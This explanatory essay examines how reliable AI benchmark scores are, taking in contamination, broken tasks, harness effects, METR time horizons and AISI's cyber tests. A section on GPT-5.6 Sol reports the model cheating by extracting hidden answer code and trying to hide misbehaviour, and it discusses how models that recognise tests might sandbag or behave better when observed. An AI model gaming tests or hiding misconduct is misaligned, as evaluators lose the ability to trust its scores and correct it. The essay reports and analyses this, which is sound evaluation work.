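In FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI tested o3, a model submits a short program that returns the answer. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong or missing answer earns 0. A model that makes up an answer therefore earns no point, just as it would after a slip in algebra. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part. Lowering that figure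 because models hallucinate would count the same errors twice, since made-up answers are already included in the 12% the model didn't earn.

Lucky guesses raise scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, it will score about *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 70% means it knew about 60% of the answers. Luck hardly matters on FrontierMath. The answer to one of its public problems was 281718171540, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

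Such scores also don't show how often a model gives a false answer rather than "I don't know", so testers should publish the number of wrong answers too. But leaving that number out doesn't inflate the score.

### Questions the models have seen

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, which raises its scores. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests, some of which check that the bug is gone and others that nothing else has broken.

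The reports, the code and the original repairs are all public, so developers can easily collect them along with other training text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for this by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its repair from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the file word for word.

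OpenAI first became suspicious of its own model when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible from their descriptions alone. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report doesn't make clear. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting by that name.

Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, but we can't simply subtract them, because the model may have worked some of them out from the surrounding code. The interrogation shows that models remember some tasks, and OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but we can't tell from this how far the total would fall on new tasks of equal difficulty.

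A more direct test for memorization is to change the questions. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites SciEval, a science benchmark that can generate new versions of its questions. GPT-4's accuracy in physics was 65% on the published questions and 26% on the new ones. If the new questions were no harder, more than half of its score on the published ones came from having seen them before.

### Right answers that the test marks wrong

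In the same audit, OpenAI found errors that lower scores. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks and found that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't ask for. One task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for extra behaviour. In one of these, the description covers one bug and the tests cover three.

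The 82 broken tasks make up 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI picked from SWE-bench Verified, but only about 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose those 138 because o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and a group selected that way will contain a higher share of broken tasks than the whole benchmark. A programmer who wrote a correct repair every time, but couldn't guess the missing details, would score about 84% on the full benchmark.

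The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. By then, models were close to the highest score they could legitimately earn, so the small gain did not show that they were running out of ability. A score well above 84% would have been suspicious, because a model could reach it only by guessing or remembering what the descriptions left out.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the advice. A filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

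Some tasks in SWE-Bench Pro raise scores because their tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. On either count, nearly a quarter of the tasks have other faults, most of which make a correct repair likely to fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

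If models could pass none of that quarter of the tasks, the best possible score would be about 76%, but one model scored 80.3%. So models must pass some tasks that they couldn't pass from a fair reading of the instructions alone. They may infer the missing details from nearby code, or they may have access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

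Mathematics benchmarks have the same trouble. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12 more, so 42% had contained an error. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If no one could earn the point on a faulty problem, even a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62% on the old Tier 4. Epoch AI says every model's score rose on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September. That is all but one of the 41 private problems.

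Some of the models' correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the benchmark. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as printed. In another case, a fault in the grading program had lowered the scores of five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 by one point each.

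Benchmark errors that affect every model equally don't change the rankings, and the errors in FrontierMath mostly didn't, but other errors affect some models more than others. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark on which the right answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". A model that habitually wrote "$5.00" would lose points on every question of that kind even if its arithmetic was right. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last to second place among the models compared after the researchers corrected the benchmark.

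A jump like that is possible when scores are close together. If ten models score between 80% and 84%, four extra points can move one from the bottom to the top. Because such small differences can change a model's rank so much, readers should also look at the scores.

The Stanford team, led by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, looked for questions that unusually many models failed, had a language model explain what might be wrong with them, and passed the results to human reviewers. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions they flagged had a flaw. That figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions they missed. Because the search looks for questions that many models fail, it is also more likely to find errors that lower scores than flaws that make a question too easy to pass.

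### Results that nobody publishes

A company can also get a flattering score from a sound test by running it many times and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that the voting site Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

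Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance. Picking the highest score then overstates the true value by two standard errors on average. If the standard error is 8 points on the site's rating scale, the published score is about 16 points too high. A 16-point gap reflects little difference in quality, since the higher-rated model wins about 52% of the votes between the two, but it may move a model up several places in the ranking.

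If the versions differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, and it is reasonable for a company to release its best model. Only the part of the lead due to luck is misleading, and a second round of votes on the winner alone would remove it.

The same problem affects celebrated single results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint in a lecture about AI's successes on open mathematics problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They add that the announcements give "a numerator without a denominator". The missing denominator doesn't weaken the claim that AI can solve some of these problems, but it makes it impossible to calculate how often AI succeeds.

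Leaving out a few questions usually distorts a score less. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* mentions that OpenAI ran o3 on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of "infrastructure challenges" with the rest. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between 67% and 71% on the whole set, whatever its results on the other 23.

### The software around the model

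Every test of a language model uses a *harness*, also called a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model the task and its tools and controls what it remembers. The Decoder reports that when Epoch AI changed only the harness on SWE-bench Verified, the score moved by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Scores also depend on which company hosts the model. On a set of science questions, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and under 40% through others, because of faults such as cut-off answers.

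The effect can be larger still on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% on another called the Provider Adapter.

On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features built into OpenAI's service to keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grows too long. The adapter produced the better result and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points higher than its score on the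 standard harness at the maximum setting.

Astra's 62.7% score is a comparison with other companies' models under equal conditions, while its 99.9% score shows what customers can do with Astra using the features OpenAI sells. The higher score is the relevant one for judging whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games at all by playing them, provided the harness contained no hints about the games.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, uses a similar test of fairness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports both the settings and the cost. OpenAI had complained in July 2026 that the official harness discarded the reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each move.

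Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that an ordinary software kit raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to nearly 100%. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, so the figure needs an outside test before anyone relies on it.

| Model | Standard harness | Other harness | Who ran the other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
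| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |

The widely reported comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two columns. TNW admits that it printed the comparison too. Astra's score is eight times Sol's in the first column and less than three times Sol's in the second. Astra is plainly the better player either way, but much of the apparent gap came from changing the harness.

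### Whether a high score shows general ability

Even if someone repaired every question, kept the test secret, fixed the harness and published every result, a sceptic could still say that the score only shows ability at the test. James Fodor, of the University of Melbourne, makes this case in *Line Goes Up?*. He starts from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks and shape their models to get them. Similarly, coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes the test worse at predicting how they will do at anything else.

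Fodor also argues that a task that requires intelligence in a person doesn't necessarily require it in a machine, with chess as the familiar example. On GPQA, a set of science questions, human experts outscored non-experts by a factor of four on the hardest questions but only two on the easier ones. Language models did about equally well on both. Fodor infers that the models reach their answers differently than people do, perhaps by superficial rules of thumb.

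I think the evidence supports the first half of that inference better than the second. A question can be hard for people because it depends on an obscure fact, but it will be no harder than the others for a model trained on the relevant papers. We therefore can't infer from a model's expert-level score that it has an expert's other abilities, which is Fodor's main point and a good one.

Fodor objects that FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model could get full marks with bad reasoning. Later tests have looked at the reasoning. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on the second round of First Proof, which used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts refereed the proofs as a journal would, without knowing who had written them, and the best model got six or seven of the ten right. Superficial rules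 for guessing an answer don't produce a proof that referees accept, so at least some of the ability that mathematics benchmarks measure is real. This result can't be extended to other subjects. Much of Fodor's other evidence concerns GPT-4 and older models.

Jiang and Zhai (2026) propose a stricter kind of test in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They describe a line of people one neighbour at a time, in shuffled order ("Amy is in front of Bob"), then ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version reverses some sentences ("Bob is behind Amy") without changing the answer. The lines range from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of questions at each length, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly.

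With 1,024 people in line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Its average accuracy over the two versions was 73%. If its answers to the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right 53% of the time (0.73 squared), so its success on one version barely predicted its success on the other. Wording also mattered on short lines. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's overall accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

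This is good evidence that a single accuracy figure can hide an unreliable method. The task doesn't even require a chain of reasoning, because a person at the end of the line appears in only one sentence, and that sentence gives the answer.

But GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting in these tests, and the two Qwen models had reasoning switched off. When Jiang and Zhai let the newer GPT-5.4 reason at length, it got 99.9% of the original questions and 99.4% of the reworded ones right on lines of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it got 94% and 65% right. The questions about the longest lines were also presented differently, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

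The standard is also severe, since a single mistake on a line of any length, in any wording, is enough to fail it. It therefore measures performance, although Jiang and Zhai intend it to test competence in Chomsky's sense. They accept that it can't identify the cause of a failure. Their curves, which show where accuracy starts to fall, seem to me more useful than the pass-or-fail result.

Models also rank differently in different fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* noted that GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, and led in mathematics but not in software engineering. If the top model in mathematics isn't the top model in software engineering, a mathematics score is a poor guide to how well a model would do legal work.

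Marcus (2026), a sceptic, calls the ARC-AGI-3 result "great and impressive" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but says that it doesn't prove general intelligence and that how robust the ability is remains "THE key question". ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, likewise thinks the score shows something but says that a near-perfect score is no proof of general intelligence.

### Scores that are harder to inflate

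Benchmark makers usually guard against contamination by keeping their questions hidden. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. This defence is weaker against OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Running a test can also expose its questions, because they pass through the computers of whoever hosts the model. Epoch ran one of DeepSeek's models on another company's machines for this reason.

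Questions that nobody had answered when the model was trained are safer. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must write a proof that a checking program accepts. Epoch AI (2026) says that, as of late October, no model it had tested had training data recent enough to include a solution to any of them. Bloom, who chose the problems, has listed solved problems as open before, but that is less likely here because he mostly picked problems that mathematicians have worked on heavily for decades.

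Outside testers can rule out selective reporting by fixing the rules in advance. In FrontierMath Erdős, every model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours on a published harness, and Epoch reports the results for all 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4. Both figures are sound. They differ because Tier 4 uses hard exercises with known answers and FrontierMath Erdős uses famous open problems, and almost all mathematics lies between the two.

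For coding, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model on the same simple harness, which provides only a command line. This makes the comparison fair, though it may understate the ability of a model designed to work with better tools.

Precautions like these protect much better against scores that are too high than against scores that are too low. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it for the checking program, so their results may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors disrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally had to mark such problems wrong. A high score under strict conditions is therefore strong evidence that a model can do the tasks in the test, but a low score may have causes other than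 inability.

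## Tests run by outside bodies

Strict test conditions are more convincing when someone other than the model's maker imposes them. People arguing about AI capability often cite two outside testers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that evaluates risks from advanced AI. Neither sells a model, so the student's brother can't dismiss their figures as a sales pitch, though both depend on the companies in other ways.

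### How METR derives a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR defines a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, not by how long the model runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

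METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has self-contained instructions and a program that scores the result. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then gives the model tools, uses a small practice set to adjust the software around the model, and has the model attempt every task in the main set six times.

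Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length. The curve amounts to

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*s*

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the odds are 1, which means a 50% chance. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are 4.

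Like a benchmark score, the result of an outside test already reflects the damage from hallucinations, misread instructions and small errors that compound over a long task. For example, an attempt counts as a failure if the model calls a function that doesn't exist and the finished program fails its tests, but as a success if the model notices the crash and fixes the mistake.

However, the horizon reflects only what the scoring program checks. A model loses no credit for a false statement in its closing summary or for clumsy code that passes. METR later found that success rates dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

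### Nearly five hours, or 27 minutes

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Both numbers come from the same curve and imply that *s* is about 0.58. With that value, the formula predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of twenty-hour tasks. It also gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure is extrapolated rather than measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

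What a system can do and what it does dependably can also change at different speeds. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong user's log of METR's scores, lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, released a few months later, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. A comparison of only two models could easily mislead, and METR finds very similar trends at the two levels over the longer run.

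If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured figure is much lower, probably because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who finds that a model handles her kind of two-hour task can therefore expect it to succeed more than half the time. She would need more than a few tries to establish that, because a model with a true success rate of 61% still has a one in twenty chance of succeeding on all six of six tries.

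The horizons are also uncertain. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 110 minutes to 21 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, the estimate became 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% in the same revision even though the model was the same, mainly because of the new tasks and chance. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

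The problem got worse as models improved. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures to use in setting an upper limit. David Rein of METR urged readers to take literally the warning that the figure is "extremely noisy".

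### What the hours mean

Critics also dispute whether human working time is a good measure of a task's difficulty. Marcus makes this objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, though he praises the care that METR put into its tasks. He has a point, because counting the letters in "strawberry" takes a person two seconds, yet models that could write a working program failed at it. But a horizon requires only that models succeed less often on longer tasks, on average, across the kinds of tasks in the suite, and METR's results show that they do. METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

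In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The tasks require no cooperation with others, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges much of this. It also says its times are probably too long because the people it hires lack the background of someone already in the job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours.

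If METR's human times were all five times too long, every horizon would be five times too long, but the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate could be wrong if the errors are concentrated in the long tasks, which mostly affect the newest models' horizons. The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR includes. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one.

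Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons with records from inside two AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while a projection of METR's chart suggests lengths 41 and 33 times greater. Part of that gap comes from the projection, which estimates horizons from other test scores and isn't a METR measurement. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure, and the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* are the company's own. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a ten-hour horizon can do a day's work at an office.

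### A model that cheated

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

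| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these ways of scoring a cheating attempt shows whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but a model may well cheat more often when it is stuck, and discarding attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. With so few failures on long tasks, the fitted curve barely drops over the range of task lengths in the suite, so the point where it crosses 50% is guesswork.

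METR therefore did not call any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It had already warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. For someone who wants work done within the rules, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three, though the true figure could be less than half or more than three times that.

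METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. An outside report can therefore depend on a company's own figures when the outside test fails.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment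 than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is that training with automatic rewards works best where a program can check the answer. A program can't check whether a new research direction is worth pursuing, and it may take a year to find out.

A test of the claim that AI can do a researcher's whole job would need real research questions and judges who know the subject. In an invented example, a tester gives a model the questions behind two unpublished papers. The model does all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers reject both of its results.

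The authors might notice faults that an automatic score for working code would miss. But two rejections would be weak evidence about the success rate, since by the bound for a run of failures they are compatible with a rate as high as 78%. The authors would also have answered the same questions themselves, which would make them expert judges but perhaps not neutral.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release, on 7 April 2026. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports the company's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws that others had missed. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, wrote of "the usual industry fanfare" and told security staff to look past the marketing. His post appeared on the blog of Airbus Protect, which sells security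 advice, so both companies had a commercial interest.

AISI had early access to Mythos. It also had an advantage over either side because it had run the same kinds of test since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, and could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It scored above 85% on the easier "apprentice" tasks, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that several rivals did about as well.

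The second kind of test is longer. AISI built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

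AISI saw the model complete the exercise in three of ten attempts, and one success is enough to show that it can do it. The sceptics were therefore wrong if they meant that the announcement was only marketing. The success rate is much less certain, since three in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may not need a high rate. If the true rate is 30% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 83%.

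That calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, which was true in the simulation. The network had no defenders watching it and lacked defensive software common in real companies, and the model lost no points for actions that would have set off an alarm. In a guarded company, the first failure might alert the staff and end the attack. AISI also gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

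Help Net Security reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI had not tested hardened networks. Readers can wrongly take the lack of a test as evidence that a model would fail, or that it would succeed.

AISI's second simulated network included industrial control equipment, and Mythos couldn't complete it. That failure was also ambiguous, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos a month later, and it completed the first exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the first exercise could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons.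 Completing the second exercise is better evidence of improvement.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

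### How independent the testers are

METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropy. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says METR takes free computing credits from the major AI companies but no cash. METR also shares a building with several groups that worry about the dangers of AI. A sceptic might therefore suspect it of wanting models to look powerful. Its handling of Sol counts against this, since METR could have made a sensational headline out of the 270-hour figure but instead told readers not to rely on it.

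METR's agreements with the companies are a bigger concern. It tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says its informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's tests on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final version.

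A reassuring report deserves somewhat less trust if the company had the right to edit it, because the company could have removed bad news. Embarrassing findings deserve more trust when they remain in a report despite that right. For example, OpenAI approved a text that said its new model tried to hide misbehaviour and cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way.

Outside testers also have little time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary. Measuring a time horizon takes METR at least one to two weeks when all goes well. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it for longer, but outsiders still need the company's permission to test an unreleased model or a version without its safeguards.

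METR got much deeper access in the second half of 2026, when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, seeing internal test scores and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of benchmark scores, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. In August Anthropic had said that its models were not yet doubling the pace of its research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the report that they already were, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

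A tester that only repeated its host's claims would not have produced that disagreement. But Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can treat the change in pace as a measurement, but without the redacted evidence they can do little to settle the dispute over its cause and have to trust METR's judgment.

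### When the test misses what the model can do

Weak elicitation can lead even an honest outside tester to underestimate a model. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 in the new system, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. The difference in task scores was statistically significant for both models. METR thinks both were sensitive to the prompts and tools around them, and that the old software happened to suit them slightly better.

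Test results also depend on the computing budget. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the 32-step exercise, and Mythos was still making more progress with more tokens at that limit. An attacker could use more, so AISI's success rate probably understates what the same model can do. A model's developers also know how it behaves better than a tester with ten days does, which is one reason to take a company's higher score seriously if it publishes its settings.

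A test score may also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour at work if the model can tell that it is being tested. METR saw Sol reason substantially about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose when tested for dangerous skills, or behave unusually well when tested for honesty. It might also focus on satisfying the scoring program, as Sol did when it cheated. The tester might not know whether the resulting score was too high or too low.

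Testers can look for this by giving a model the same task in two forms, one that resembles a test and one that resembles ordinary work. They can also read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, which OpenAI let METR do with Sol. That reasoning is more useful because OpenAI avoids training models on how it looks, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

METR found it fairly reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because it might only be better at avoiding detection. It says no ordinary test before release can rule this out, and that checking would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

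## Results that can be checked without trusting anyone

Readers can check a mathematical proof without access to a company's internal systems. If they follow every step and find no gap, they have good reason to believe the theorem, no matter who wrote the proof or what the writer stood to gain. A *verifier* is a procedure that judges an output without relying on its author. Proof-checking software is the strictest kind, and the test suites in coding benchmarks are looser.

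A model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if a sound checker can test its answers. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem in only 2% of tries. In 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the checker will pick it out. If each try costs a dollar, a solution costs $50 on average. Hallucinations in the other tries waste money, but nobody has to read them, so the hallucination argument is much weaker here. The self-interest argument is also much weaker, because a sceptic can run the checker herself, and a company's wish to sell subscriptions doesn't affect the result.

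All of this depends on how often the checker accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the same model produces 10,000 answers, 200 of them right, and three checkers each accept 95% of the right ones.

| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 190 | 10 | 95% |

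The checker in the top row judges 95% of answers correctly, yet only 28% of the answers it accepts are right. More tries don't raise that share. As a rule of thumb, the checker's false acceptance rate has to be well below the model's success rate, so harder problems need stricter checkers. If the model solved one problem in 10,000, even the checker in the bottom row would accept about ten wrong answers for every right one.

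### Many tries and a filter

Google DeepMind built FunSearch on this principle in 2023. A language model writes short programs, ordinary software runs and scores them, and the best ones go back into the prompt as examples for the next round. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each direction, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Anyone can check the result on a laptop by testing all of the roughly 22 million triples of those points, without knowing anything about the model.

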